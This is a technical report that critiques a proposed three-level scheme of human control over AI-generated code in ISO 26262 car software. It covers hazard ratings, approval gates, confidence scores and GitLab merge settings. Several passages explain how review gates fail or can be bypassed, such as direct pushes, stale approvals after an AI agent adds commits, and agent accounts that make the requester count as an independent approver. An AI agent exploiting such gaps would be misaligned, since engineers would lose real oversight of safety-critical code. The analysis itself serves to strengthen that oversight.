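# Three levels of human control over AI-generated code in safety-critical car software

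## How safety-critical car software is written, checked and approved

Software brakes, steers and accelerates a modern car, and an error in some of that software can kill people. Carmakers and their suppliers develop it under ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Companies use Automotive SPICE, an assessment model from the German car industry association, to judge their suppliers' working methods. Both date from a time when people wrote the code by hand or drew diagrams that a fixed program turned into code. Language models now write some of the code, and companies must decide when a person has to review it and what power that person has to stop it.

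*ASPICE with AI* (Stepien, 2026), a handbook for engineers, proposes three levels of human control: a person reviews the AI's output afterwards, approves it before it goes into the product, or makes the decision with the AI only assisting. Engineers call such arrangements human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must review, approve or decide at a defined point. The model is one practitioner's proposal, not a standard. The level of control depends on the risk of the task.

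### From a hazard to an integrity level

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a car's electronics, a definition repeated in its companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). Under Part 3 of ISO 26262, engineers first define the system, then look for hazards in specific driving situations, classify each hazardous event and write a safety goal to address it. The classification yields the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest).

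Three ratings go into it:

- Severity is the harm to people: S1 for light and moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, S3 for injuries that are fatal or may be.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability is the chance that the people involved avoid the harm by reacting in time: C1 for simply controllable, C2 for normally controllable, C3 for difficult or impossible to control. The people involved include those in other cars.

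The standard sets out the result as a table of 36 combinations, but the table reduces to a sum of the three digits:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

QM stands for quality management. It means the company's ordinary quality process is enough and that ISO 26262 sets no safety requirements for the hazard.

For example, a software fault might command maximum brake pressure in a car travelling at 120 km/h in heavy motorway traffic, although neither the driver nor any other system has asked for it. If the car behind runs into it, people may die, so severity is S3. Motorway traffic is an everyday situation, so exposure is E4. The driver in front cannot release brakes that the software is applying, and the driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, so the hazard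 gets ASIL D. Engineers then write a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended deceleration", and the software requirements they derive from it inherit ASIL D.

The rating depends heavily on judgement. An analyst who thinks following drivers normally brake in time will choose C2, which lowers the same hazard to ASIL C. A hazard that could kill someone is not always rated ASIL D. For example, a fault that disables stability control during a violent evasive manoeuvre at high speed is rated S3 and C3, but such manoeuvres are rare (E2), so the result is ASIL B.

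The hill-hold function, which keeps a car from rolling back when the driver moves off on a slope, can sit in the same control unit as the emergency brake. If it fails, the driver feels the car move and presses the brake pedal. Plausible ratings of S1, E3 and C1 add up to 5, which puts the function at QM, and raising the severity to S2 would not change that. One control unit can therefore hold both QM and ASIL D code, if engineers can show that the QM code cannot interfere with the rest. The rating depends on the hazard, not on the control unit or the kind of programming task. This matters for any scheme that assigns human control by task type, because "tidy up this function" may be a QM job or an ASIL D job.

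ISO 26262 covers incorrect braking only when a malfunction causes it. Automatic emergency braking can also brake incorrectly when every part works as designed, because it has misread the scene, and ISO 21448 covers that. The physical danger is the same in both cases. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) lists rear-end collisions among the risks of unnecessary braking. Automatic emergency braking has been mandatory for newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024.

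### One change, from requirement to release

Betschinske and Peters built a simplified emergency brake in simulation for their study. The function predicts the paths of nearby road users five seconds ahead, 25 times a second. If a predicted collision persists for more than 0.3 seconds, the function brakes partially once the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully once it falls below 0.6 seconds. Suppose a production system lacks the 0.3-second condition and brakes for obstacles that aren't there, so a team has to add the condition.

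The work starts with a written requirement. According to the *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide*, which the testing and certification company UL based on version 4.0 of the model, a good requirement is unambiguous and verifiable. For example, "request braking only after a collision prediction has persisted for more than 0.3 seconds" meets that standard, while "ignore brief predictions" does not. The 0.3-second threshold is a safety trade-off. The wait does not delay braking for an obstacle that the sensors detect early, but for a pedestrian who steps out late it can delay braking by the full 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres.

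The next step is design, in which the architect decides which software component will do the timing and how it gets its data. Many teams work within AUTOSAR, the car industry's standard software architecture, which separates driving functions from the layers that deal with the hardware. The detailed design then sets value ranges and physical units. Mistakes are easy to make here when converting seconds into frames. At 25 frames a second, frames are 40 milliseconds apart. Eight consecutive frames span only seven gaps, or 280 milliseconds, so a function that counts to eight looks plausible but brakes too early. It needs nine frames to cover 0.3 seconds.

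An engineer writes the code, usually in C, and runs static analysis on it, in which a program inspects the source text without executing it. The analysis usually checks the code against MISRA C, a set of rules that restricts the language for critical systems. For instance, the rules discourage requesting memory while the program runs and mixing number types carelessly. This check will catch a forbidden memory call but not a count of eight where the design needs nine, because either number is legal C.

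Traceability, which means recording links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, helps with errors of that kind. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example modelled on production code at the supplier AUMOVIO. A comment above a function cites two requirement numbers and carries the tag ASIL-D. Engineers keep the text of the requirements in a separate database, and one of the two specifies an engine speed between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. A reviewer can compare the code with that text. Someone still has to make the comparison, because, as UL notes repeatedly, the existence of links does not make the linked items consistent. The eight-frame counter, for example, could be correctly linked to the 0.3-second requirement and still not meet it.

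Another engineer then reviews the change and, if satisfied, approves the merge. Merging adds the change to the shared version of the code from which the product is built. Zinovyeva and colleagues write that in safety-critical automotive work, every change goes through review, tracing and a check against the coding standards before anyone can commit it to the code base. Automotive SPICE is less strict about timing. UL lists static analysis, code review and unit testing as examples of ways to verify a unit of code, but the description of the verification process does not link them to merging.

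Testing follows the same stages in reverse order. Engineers draw the sequence as a V, with design on the left and tests on the right. Each test level checks the product against the design level opposite it, as Stepien explains in the chapter *Software Engineering Processes*. Unit tests check the counter against its detailed design, and a test with exactly eight frames would expose the error. Integration tests check the assembled components against the architecture, and software tests check the software against its requirements. System tests and validation follow, on the bench and in the vehicle.

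Mileage alone is a poor safeguard at this stage. When Betschinske and Peters replayed recordings of almost 36,000 kilometres of motorway driving through their simplified brake, it never intervened. In only 602 kilometres of recordings from road intersections, it produced 169 braking events to evaluate. A team that tested the new condition only on the motorway recordings would have seen neither correct nor incorrect braking.

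Before delivery, someone approves the release against criteria the team set in advance. Automotive SPICE lets the company decide who that is and who signs at the earlier points. In the chapter *HITL Decision Making*, Stepien proposes five mandatory approvals, which fit into the sequence as follows.

| Stage | Automotive SPICE process | Who approves, in Stepien's list |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | SYS.2, SWE.1 | Systems engineer, with the customer's sign-off |
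| Architecture | SYS.3, SWE.2 | Architect, at a review meeting with stakeholders |
| Detailed design and coding | SWE.3 | No separate approval |
| Static analysis, code review, unit tests | SWE.4 | Engineer, who approves the merge |
| Safety review, for ASIL B and above | No separate process | Safety engineer, who signs a report |
| Integration, software and system tests | SWE.5, SWE.6, SYS.4, SYS.5 | No separate approval |
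| Release | SPL.2 | Project manager |

This is one author's list, and companies divide the roles differently. On his list, nobody signs off on the tests themselves, so the safety engineer and the project manager have to judge whether the results are good enough.

### Code from fixed rules and code from a language model

Zinovyeva and colleagues date automotive code generation to the late 1980s and 1990s, when the first systems used rule-based transformation. Today, an engineer commonly draws a control function as a diagram of connected blocks, and the generator translates each block into C by a fixed rule. The same diagram, with the same generator version and settings, gives the same code every time. Engineers can therefore test the generator, keep a list of its known faults and trace a faulty line of code back to the rule that produced it.

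A large language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and repeats. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) describes the output as a statistically likely continuation of the text so far, in contrast to the symbolic reasoning of traditional programming tools. The code is usually sensible, but it can call a function that does not exist or drop a constraint without warning, and faulty code often looks convincing at first glance. Because the software normally picks at random among several likely tokens, the same request can produce different code each time. Fixed settings reduce this variation, but the output can still change when the vendor updates the model.

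Repeatability alone would not make a language model's code correct. A model that wrote the eight-frame counter every time would be repeatable but wrong, and no engineer could look up the rule behind the mistake. ISO 26262 uses tool confidence levels to decide how much evidence a development tool needs, but language models fit this procedure awkwardly.

Some teams combine the two techniques. Petrovic and colleagues distinguish direct generation, which turns a text description straight into code, from indirect generation, which first produces an intermediate model. One project they cite went from written requirements to a diagram in the modelling tool Simulink, and then from the diagram to C. Engineers can check the diagram before any C is generated.

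How much a reviewer has to read and understand depends heavily on how the team uses the model. With completion, the editor proposes the rest of a line while the programmer types, and the programmer judges a few words with the design fresh in mind. With function generation, the model receives a function's name, inputs, documentation and requirements and returns the whole body, which a reviewer can compare with that specification. An agent receives a goal, chooses which files to open and which tools to run, and may return changes to a dozen files at once.

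In the braking example, completion might supply the number in the comparison, and function generation might write the whole persistence check. An agent might also change the interface, the configuration and the unit tests, and its tests could contain the same eight-frame mistake as the code and therefore pass. In a design study with industry practitioners, Heander and colleagues found that the main difficulty in reviewing such multi-file changes is deciding how far to trust them (cited in Zinovyeva and colleagues).

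### What "after the fact" can mean

The rest of this report refers to three kinds of human control. In a review after the fact, a person examines work that the AI has already completed without asking anyone. With approval before merging, a change can enter the shared version only if a person consents. In a human-led decision, a person chooses and the AI supplies information or alternatives. One example of a human-led decision is whether 0.3 seconds is the right wait for an emergency brake.

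"After the fact" could mean after the code is generated or after it is merged, and Stepien's text supports both readings. In *HITL Decision Making*, he writes that work at Level 1 needs no prior approval, but he places the human check in code review, which in his own list of approvals ends with permission to merge. Another chapter, *HITL Integration Protocol*, defines human-in-the-loop as review and approval "before integration", which rules out a first look after the merge. A third, *The AI Automation Framework*, requires only that a person review, approve or monitor at defined points, which would allow monitoring code that is already in the product.

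The difference hardly matters for a comment that documents a function, but Level 1 also includes simple refactoring, which restructures code without any intended change in behaviour. Suppose an AI tool refactors the persistence check and changes nine frames to eight. If a reviewer reads the change between generation and the merge, she rejects it before it affects anything else.

If she reads the code after the merge, an automated pipeline may already have built the software, colleagues may have based their own work on it, and a test car may be driving with it. If she finds a fault then, she has to get it removed, when earlier she could have kept it out by withholding her approval. Every test run since the merge is also in doubt. If she is busy that week, nobody may have a reason to look again until the release approval, and a project manager is unlikely to count frames. For code that can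 command the brakes, Level 1 is defensible only if the review takes place after the code is generated and before it is merged.

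## The three-level model as published

Stepien sets out the three levels in one chapter of an online book. Its front page gives the title as *ASPICE with AI Integration* (Stepien, 2026) and the number of chapters as 218, although the sidebar lists 201. *Copyright and Legal Information* (Stepien, 2025) lists the publisher as "Self-Published" and dates the current version, 2.1.0, to 7 March 2026. The title page, which uses the book's more formal name, *AI-Augmented Product Development* (Stepien, 2025), lists the ISBN as "To be assigned", and no publisher seems to have issued an edition.

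In *About the Author* (Stepien), Stepien says that he used AI tools "extensively" to write the book and that a person reviewed every word, so the book was produced by the method it recommends. He also says that he has led teams building safety-critical embedded systems, and he lists credentials as a provisional Automotive SPICE assessor and a functional safety professional. He gives no warranty that the advice is accurate or suitable for any particular purpose. This is normal for a handbook, but a safety team should know it before copying his rules or code.

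### Tasks, actions and approvals

In *HITL Decision Making*, Stepien defines each level by its tasks, what the AI and the person do, and the form of approval.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Formatting code, writing documentation, simple refactoring | Generating code and tests, extracting requirements | Architecture, safety requirements, trade-offs |
| The AI | Produces the output without waiting for consent | Proposes an output | Supplies information and alternatives |
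| The person | Reviews it afterwards | Reviews and approves it before the merge | Makes the decision |
| Approval | Ordinary code review | Required before merging | Written record of the person's decision |
| Risk, in Stepien's summary | Low | Medium | High |

His example for Level 1 is a comment block above a function that calculates a safe following distance. The AI describes the input and the result, and writes a tag that links the function to software requirement SWE-045-11. The tag matters more than the rest of the comment because it is a traceability record. In *HITL Integration Protocol*, a script collects such tags into a table that a requirements engineer only spot-checks. The code reviewer there uses a checklist to confirm that the tag is present, the requirement exists and a test case covers the function. A tag that cites the wrong requirement would pass the first two checks, and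 the reviewer would catch it at the third only by opening the test case.

The Level 2 example is the distance function itself. The AI writes it, and a person reviews it, adds error handling and approves it.

In the Level 3 example, an engineer has to choose a method for sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. The AI offers a Kalman filter, a long-established algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, with 95% accuracy at no extra cost. It also offers machine learning, with 98% accuracy for €50,000. The engineer picks the Kalman filter because the requirement is 95%, and documents her choice. She makes the decision, but both accuracy figures came from the AI, and nobody checks them. If the filter's true accuracy were 94%, she would have chosen a method that fails the requirement.

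### The kind of task and the safety level

The same chapter contains a decision matrix for six kinds of work. The last column of the table below compares the matrix with the three levels, which Stepien does not do.

| Work | AI autonomy | The person | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate (repetitive standard code) | High | Reviews | Level 1 |
| Unit tests | Medium | Approves or changes them, adds edge cases | Level 2 |
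| Code review | Medium | Makes the final decision on what the AI flags | Level 2 |
| Requirements extraction | Low | Gives final approval | Level 2 by task, Level 3 by risk |
| Architecture decisions | None | Decides | Level 3 |
| Safety logic, ASIL B and above | None | Designs and implements it | None |

Requirements extraction has no clear level, because Stepien lists it at Level 2 but rates it high risk in the matrix, and high-risk tasks belong to Level 3. For safety logic at ASIL B or above, the matrix is stricter than any of the levels because it requires a person to write the code by hand. Level 3 only requires a person to make the decision.

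The more serious problem is that five of the rows classify work by the kind of task, while the row for safety logic classifies it by safety level. Every piece of code has both, so the two criteria can conflict. Refactoring an emergency brake's persistence check is a Level 1 task, but if the check is ASIL D safety logic, an AI should not write it at all. Stepien gives no rule for which criterion takes precedence.

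Stepien's own examples break the rule about safety logic. The distance function at Level 2 is named ACC_CalculateSafeDistance, after adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. *Automotive ECU Development*, his case study, describes an ACC control unit rated ASIL B, whose developers write its 25,000 lines of C with the help of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *HITL Integration Protocol* contains a checklist for reviewing AI-generated ASIL B code, with this control unit as the example.

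The Level 2 example can be defended if "safety logic" means only SafetyMonitor, a separate component that Stepien describes as an ASIL B watchdog. He lists following distance among the unit's functional requirements, not its safety requirements. Under this reading, people could write the watchdog and leave the distance function to the AI, but they would have to show that the watchdog detects a wrong distance before the car gets too close. The case study's safety requirements include range checks on sensor inputs, but not on the calculated distance. This defence also does not help with the checklist, which is explicitly for AI-generated ASIL B code.

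Stepien also reports that the case-study project took 17.5 months against a planned 18, received an ASIL B certificate, and had 1.6 defects per thousand lines, or 40 in the whole program. He calls the case a real-world example but anonymises the customer, so outsiders cannot check the figures. He compares the schedule with an estimate of 28 months without AI, not with a second project, and he does not say how many of the 40 defects were in AI-written code or what kind of review had missed them. The results therefore do not show whether the three levels work.

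In another chapter, *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns*, Stepien does base the amount of human control on the ASIL. He describes six patterns of cooperation. A reviewer may accept, change or reject what the AI produces, while an approver can only approve or reject it. A monitor watches overall figures, and an auditor samples the logs later. Under escalation, the AI settles routine cases and passes difficult ones to a person. A collaborator works with the AI over repeated rounds.

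| Class | What Stepien permits |
|---|---|
| QM | All six patterns |
| ASIL A | All six, but monitoring only where the AI decides nothing, such as running a build |
| ASIL B | As for ASIL A, but auditing only with weekly reviews, and monitoring only of builds and tests |
| ASIL C | Reviewer, approver, collaborator; escalation only if the AI settles fewer than 10% of cases alone |
| ASIL D | Reviewer, approver, collaborator; no autonomous decisions by the AI |

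At ASIL C and D, a qualified functional safety engineer must take part in the review or approval. Stepien gives no source for the 10% limit or the weekly cycle. He allows an AI to generate code at every ASIL as long as a suitable person examines it, which contradicts the matrix.

Most of this fits together if the kind of task sets the starting level and the ASIL can only raise it. An AI could then refactor a QM function at Level 1, but the same refactoring in ASIL D code would need approval before the merge from someone qualified in functional safety. A team that adopts this reading has to drop the matrix's ban on AI-written safety logic. If it keeps the ban, it cannot use the checklist for AI-generated ASIL B code. Stepien cites a clause of ISO 26262 for mandatory human approval from ASIL B upwards, but the citation does not settle whether he means that humans must write the code or only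 approve it.

### A second scale that runs the other way

The book also has an automation scale, numbered in the opposite direction. In *Automation Levels L0-L3*, L0 is work without AI and L3 is full automation. Stepien notes in *The AI Automation Framework* that the percentages are illustrative.

| Automation level | Human / AI effort | Who decides | Nearest of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
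| L0 | 100% / 0% | The person alone | None |
| L1 | 75% / 25% | The person, with AI suggestions | Level 3 |
| L2 | 30% / 70% | The AI proposes, the person approves | Level 2 |
| L3 | 10% / 90% | The AI acts, the person monitors | Level 1, loosely |

L3 only loosely matches Level 1, because at Level 1 somebody reviews each change, while at L3 people watch the overall results and make spot checks.

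An instruction to run a refactoring tool "at level 3" could therefore mean either that an engineer decides on every change or that nobody looks at most of them. *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns* adds a third numbering, for escalation, in which L3 is the functional safety engineer. A company that adopts the model would be safer using names instead of numbers.

The automation scale has the same conflict between task and risk. Stepien recommends L2 for detailed design and coding, regardless of ASIL. But *The AI Automation Framework* places an activity at L0 or L1 if an AI error in it would have a high impact, and writing code that can command the brakes is surely such an activity.

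He also sets conditions for moving up the scale, which the three-level model does not do. A team first runs the AI in shadow mode, comparing its suggestions with what people do, and switches the suggestions on once the two agree more than 70% of the time. To prepare for L2, the team needs people to accept 90% of the suggestions, and to prepare for L3, it needs proof of 99% accuracy, after which reviewers check less often.

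The acceptance rate is a poor basis for reducing control, because it depends on how reviewers behave as well as how good the code is. If a reviewer approves everything without checking it, the acceptance rate is 100% and the AI qualifies for more autonomy. Stepien acknowledges this danger in *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns*, where he treats a rate above 95% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Under his two thresholds together, a high rate counts as earned trust only between 90% and 95%. The accuracy condition for L3 is better, but it treats all errors alike. One wrong change in a hundred might be a misspelt comment or a brake that acts one frame too early.

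### Gates, escalation, scores and the log

Stepien calls the five mandatory approvals described earlier "quality gates". *HITL Decision Making* also lists the AI's role and the evidence for each gate. The AI extracts requirements from the customer's specification, and the evidence is a frozen version in the requirements database. The AI draws diagrams for the architecture review. It generates code and flags MISRA violations, and the evidence is a completed checklist. It has no role at the safety review. At release, it drafts the release notes, and the evidence is the release tag and the published files.

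The code review gate is less strict than it looks. One of the three verdicts on the ASIL B checklist in *HITL Integration Protocol* is to approve the code with comments and fix minor issues in the next iteration. Code with known faults can therefore be merged into the shared version and corrected afterwards, and Stepien does not define "minor".

In Stepien's model, a decision has to go higher up if it is architectural, involves a safety trade-off or regulatory compliance, changes a customer requirement, or would take more than €10,000 or two weeks. In his example, an AI suggests moving to Adaptive AUTOSAR, a newer variant of the architecture, which would require €150,000 of tools. The question passes from a senior engineer to the architect, the project manager and finally the customer. The team stays with the classic variant because the customer does not need over-the-air software updates.

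He also wants the AI to stop and ask in situations that include safety decisions, vague requirements such as "respond quickly", conflicting constraints, and bugs it has failed to fix in three attempts. Both sets of triggers work only when a person or the AI recognises that there is a decision to make. For example, a refactoring that changes nine frames to eight costs nothing and doesn't change the architecture. It does change a safety trade-off, but anyone who noticed that would already have found the fault.

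To decide how closely to look, reviewers can use a confidence score out of ten. Stepien scores a parser for messages on the CAN bus, the network over which a car's control units communicate:

- It compiles: +2
- Its tests pass: +2
- It has no MISRA violations: +2
- It handles null pointers (references to no valid memory): +1
- It does not handle a timeout, when messages stop arriving: −1

The total is 6, or medium confidence, and the engineer is to add the timeout handling and then approve the code. The paper does not explain how code could reach 10.

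Because the points are added together, easy successes can make up for a dangerous fault. If a parser for the speed signal lacks timeout handling, the software may keep using an old speed after the messages stop. The parser loses one point for this and still scores 6. The eight-frame counter also scores 6 before anyone has checked the frame count, if the AI's tests share its mistake. Stepien assigns safety-critical logic to the low-confidence group, which needs heavy review or a rewrite, but he does this in a separate list that doesn't affect the points.

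*Human-in-the-Loop Patterns* uses a different scale, on which the AI's own confidence, from 0 to 1, determines who checks its output. At 0.95 or above, the AI proceeds alone. From 0.80 to 0.95 it proceeds but people audit the logs, and from 0.60 to 0.80 a person reviews the output. An expert takes the case from 0.40 to 0.60, and below 0.40 the AI declines to act. For ASIL C and D, Stepien raises every threshold by 0.10. The threshold for acting alone would then be 1.05, which is above the maximum, so the AI could never act alone. Yet his example of this adjustment lets braking code through at 0.95. A team that copied the example into its routing software would allow what his ASIL table forbids.

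He warns against relying on the model's reported confidence alone. He recommends that the team run the AI on examples with known answers, compare its confidence with how often it was right, and repeat this every quarter. For the AI to act alone, his target is an accuracy above 95%, which still allows almost one error in twenty.

The last instrument is the decision log. The sample entry in *HITL Decision Making* again concerns the distance function. An engineer, John Smith, finds that the AI's version accepts negative speeds, lacks the requirement tag and violates a MISRA rule on mixing number types. He corrects these faults, and a senior engineer, Alice Johnson, approves the merge. An auditor could later see who changed what, but not the ASIL, the level of control or which tests were run, because the template has no fields for them.

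The entry also shows why a log should contain the code. Stepien leaves a placeholder where the AI's output belongs, so readers can't check the MISRA finding against the code. The finding does not apply to the version of the function he prints at Level 2, where all the numbers have the same type. Smith may have been looking at different code, or the finding may be wrong.

### What the worked examples do when they run

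The distance function divides the speed in km/h by 3.6 to get metres per second, then multiplies by two seconds. At 100 km/h it returns about 55.6 metres, which is correct for a two-second gap. At −10 km/h it returns −5.6 metres. Any real gap is larger than that, so a controller that compared the real gap with this result would calculate that the car had room to accelerate.

Smith's correction treats a negative speed as zero. The function then returns a distance of 0 metres, which is smaller than any real gap. Under the safety requirements in *Automotive ECU Development*, however, a sensor value outside its range must trigger a fault and switch the cruise control off. This cruise control holds speeds between 30 and 180 km/h, so a negative value while it is active almost certainly means a faulty signal. Unless another component checks the signal first, the correction hides the fault from the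 rest of the system.

Both engineers also missed a possible conflict with the system requirements. The driver can choose a gap of 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 seconds, but the function always uses 2.0. At 100 km/h, a driver who has chosen 2.5 seconds should get a gap of 69.4 metres but gets 55.6, unless another component adjusts the result. The requirement also contradicts itself, because it sets a minimum of two seconds but allows 1.5. A code reviewer cannot resolve that contradiction, and the systems engineer who approved the requirements should have sent this one back.

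Stepien's next example is an emergency brake. The AI's version applies full braking whenever other software calls the function. In the version he presents as the human override, the function first checks whether "the sensor" is valid. If it is not, the function logs an error and returns without braking. It also returns without braking below 5 km/h, which the code comment explains as not braking when the car has stopped.

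The override stops a broken sensor from triggering full braking, which on a motorway could cause the ASIL D rear-end collision described earlier. But if the sensor fails while a pedestrian is in front of the car, the car does not brake. The function returns no result to the software that called it, so that software cannot warn the driver or try a second sensor. A car at 4 km/h still covers more than a metre every second, and in a car park there may be a child behind or in front of it. The brake also stays off if a faulty speed signal reads zero while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, unless the validity check covers that signal.

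Stepien justifies the override by saying that an AI does not understand sensor failure and redundancy, but his corrected version has no redundancy. His cruise-control case study, by contrast, requires that the failure of a single sensor must not cause unsafe behaviour. He also handles a very similar question more carefully in *HITL Integration Protocol*, where an AI asks what an emergency brake should do if the brake actuator fails, lists three options and must wait for a safety engineer. By that standard, one programmer should not have settled the override's safety trade-off alone.

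In the third example, the AI's function allocates memory while the program runs, which MISRA C discourages. The human version reserves a fixed block of 1,024 bytes and returns its address. Stepien marks this version as compliant, but every caller gets the same address. If one component stores radar data there and another then stores camera data, the camera data overwrites the radar data. The new function also no longer takes a size argument, so it cannot return an error when a caller needs 2,000 bytes, and the caller may write past the end of the block. A unit test that calls the function once would still pass.

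These are short teaching examples, not production code, and they cannot show how often reviewers make such mistakes, but they do show that a person's correction needs as much checking as the AI's output. In each case someone found a real weakness and replaced the code with a version that has a different weakness, or the same one in another form. Approving that version would establish who consented and when, but as evidence of safety the approval would be no stronger than the comparisons and tests the approver made first. Whether the brake is safe with a failed sensor depends on the hazard analysis, and a test with two calls would show in seconds whether two callers get separate memory.

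### Whether the merge gate can stop anything

Level 2 requires that no change can be merged without approval. Stepien's *HITL Integration Protocol* gives a sample configuration for GitLab, a platform where teams store code and run automated jobs on every change. A developer or an AI agent submits a change as a merge request. A sequence of jobs, called a pipeline, then builds and tests the software and prepares an AI-written review report. A person has to start the next job by hand, and a final stage merges the change and loads the software onto the control unit. Stepien says that the review "cannot be bypassed".

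That is wrong under GitLab's default settings. The review job is set to `when: manual`. According to GitLab's *Control how jobs run*, a manual job is optional by default unless its author defines it in a `rules` block, which the sample does not use. An optional job's status does not count towards the pipeline's status. Adding the line `allow_failure: false` fixes this, as dhershkovitch (2021) showed on GitLab's website. The pipeline then stops at the job and shows as blocked. A blocked pipeline prevents a merge only in projects that have turned on a separate setting, "Pipelines must succeed".

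Even with the extra line, the review job cannot block the final job, because the two never run in the same pipeline. The review job runs only in pipelines for merge requests, and the final job runs only on the main branch (GitLab's name for the shared version) after the merge. Any code that reaches the main branch, builds and passes the automated jobs there therefore goes on to the control unit, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

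Failed tests may not stop a merge either. Stepien sets only the review job to run for merge requests, not the build and test jobs. When several kinds of pipeline run for one merge request, GitLab checks only the merge request pipeline for success, according to its *auto merge* documentation. The sample also checks MISRA rules with cppcheck, which Stepien considers insufficient on its own for ASIL B.

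The job only prints a line of text, so starting it is not a code review. Anyone with permission to merge into the branch can start it, including the engineer who asked the AI for the change.

GitLab has a separate approval function that suits Level 2 better. GitLab describes the function's settings in *Merge request approval rules* and *Merge request approval settings*. Several defaults are too loose for safety-critical code.

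| Setting | Default | For a binding gate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | No minimum until the project sets one | At least one, from named people |
| Approval by the author of the merge request | Forbidden | Keep |
| Approval by people who added commits (saved changes) | Allowed | Forbid |
| Changing the approval rules within a merge request | Allowed, even for its author | Forbid |
| Existing approvals when someone adds commits | GitLab removes them | Keep |
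| Password or single sign-on before approving | Not required | Require |
| Successful pipeline before merging | Not required | Require |
| Direct changes to the main branch | Maintainers can make them | Allow nobody |

Without the rule about new commits, a reviewer could approve a counter with nine frames, the AI agent could then change it to eight, and the old approval would still allow the merge.

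Direct changes are the widest gap. Someone with permission to push code straight to a protected branch needs no merge request and can therefore skip the approval rules, according to an older version of GitLab's *Protected branches*. GitLab protects the main branch by default, but a customer complained in *Default Protected Branches*, an entry in GitLab's issue tracker, that maintainers could still push to it. The customer wanted nobody to have that right.

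According to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*, approvals are optional in the free edition, and only the paid Premium and Ultimate editions can require them. A team on the free edition can approximate this requirement with a blocking manual job, a mandatory successful pipeline and a ban on direct pushes, but GitLab will then record only that someone started a job, which doesn't show that an independent person approved the code.

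AI agents create a further difficulty because GitLab distinguishes authors from approvers by their accounts. If an agent submits a merge request under its own account, the engineer who gave it the task is neither the author nor a committer, so GitLab treats her as independent and lets her approve the work. Scripts can also give approvals, and GitLab offers advice for teams that automate them. To ensure that a person approves, a team has to name the eligible people, keep agent accounts off the list and require a password or single sign-on for each approval.

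The approval rules can also make the level of control depend on the ASIL. A GitLab project can name "code owners" for particular files and require their approval before a change to those files enters a protected branch. If the safety engineer owns every file that contains code rated ASIL B or above, an AI agent cannot get a refactoring of the brake logic merged as a harmless Level 1 task. This works only if engineers keep ASIL-rated code in separate files and update the list of owners when a rating changes. An administrator can switch the rules off, so the company must also control who has administrator rights.

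## What ISO 26262 asks of reviewers as the integrity level rises

A team can set up GitLab to block any change to ASIL B code until a safety engineer approves it. Stepien writes in *HITL Decision Making* that ISO 26262 requires human approval for safety-critical decisions from ASIL B upwards, but the clause he cites, 9.4.3 in Part 6 of the 2018 edition, is about choosing test cases.

### What clause 9.4.3 covers

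According to ISO, Part 6 covers software development from the safety requirements to the testing of the embedded software. Its clause 9 covers the verification of software units, the smallest pieces that engineers test separately. MathWorks' guide *Assess Requirements-Based Testing for ISO 26262* gives the subject of 9.4.3 as "Methods for deriving test cases". Under that clause, engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, link the two, and review whether the tests are correct and complete. Code review comes under 9.4.2, where Parasoft, a vendor of analysis tools, places walk-throughs and inspections.

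Stepien's threshold may come from a table of methods for deriving test cases, reproduced in Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook for the modelling tool SCADE. Two of the table's four methods, testing at boundary values and testing one value from each class of similar inputs, go from "recommended" at ASIL A to "highly recommended" at ASIL B. The other two have the same rating at every ASIL. The change at ASIL B is therefore in recommendations about tests.

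People still have work to do under this clause. In MathWorks' example checklist of five questions for reviewing tests, software can answer two, whether every test links to a requirement and whether every requirement links to a test. MathWorks leaves the other three to manual review. They ask whether the link goes to the right requirement, whether the test defines what counts as a pass, and whether it properly tests the requirement. If an AI wrote both the code and its tests, a reviewer answering these three questions could discover that both contain the same mistake.

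### Methods and their ratings

Clause 9.4.2 requires engineers to verify each unit. Among other things, they need evidence that the code follows its design, implements the safety measures, and does nothing unintended. The standard rates methods for producing this evidence. In the table below, which follows Ansys, ++ means highly recommended and + means recommended. According to Black Duck, another tool vendor, o means there is no recommendation for or against the method.

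| Method or measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal verification | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Boundary value analysis | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
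| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | + | + | + | ++ |

The standard lists these methods as alternatives, so even a "highly recommended" method is not compulsory. A company must choose a suitable combination, prefer methods with higher ratings and justify its choice. It could in principle verify ASIL D code without an inspection, but it would have to explain how its other methods make up for the missing one.

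In a walk-through, the developer explains the work step by step to colleagues. An inspection follows a formal procedure, normally with a checklist and a moderator. The shift from walk-throughs to inspections at ASIL B suits AI-generated code, because a walk-through depends on a developer who can explain the choices. An engineer who asked a language model for a function can explain only what she has worked out by reading it. The model can also generate an explanation, but it may be wrong in the same way as the code.

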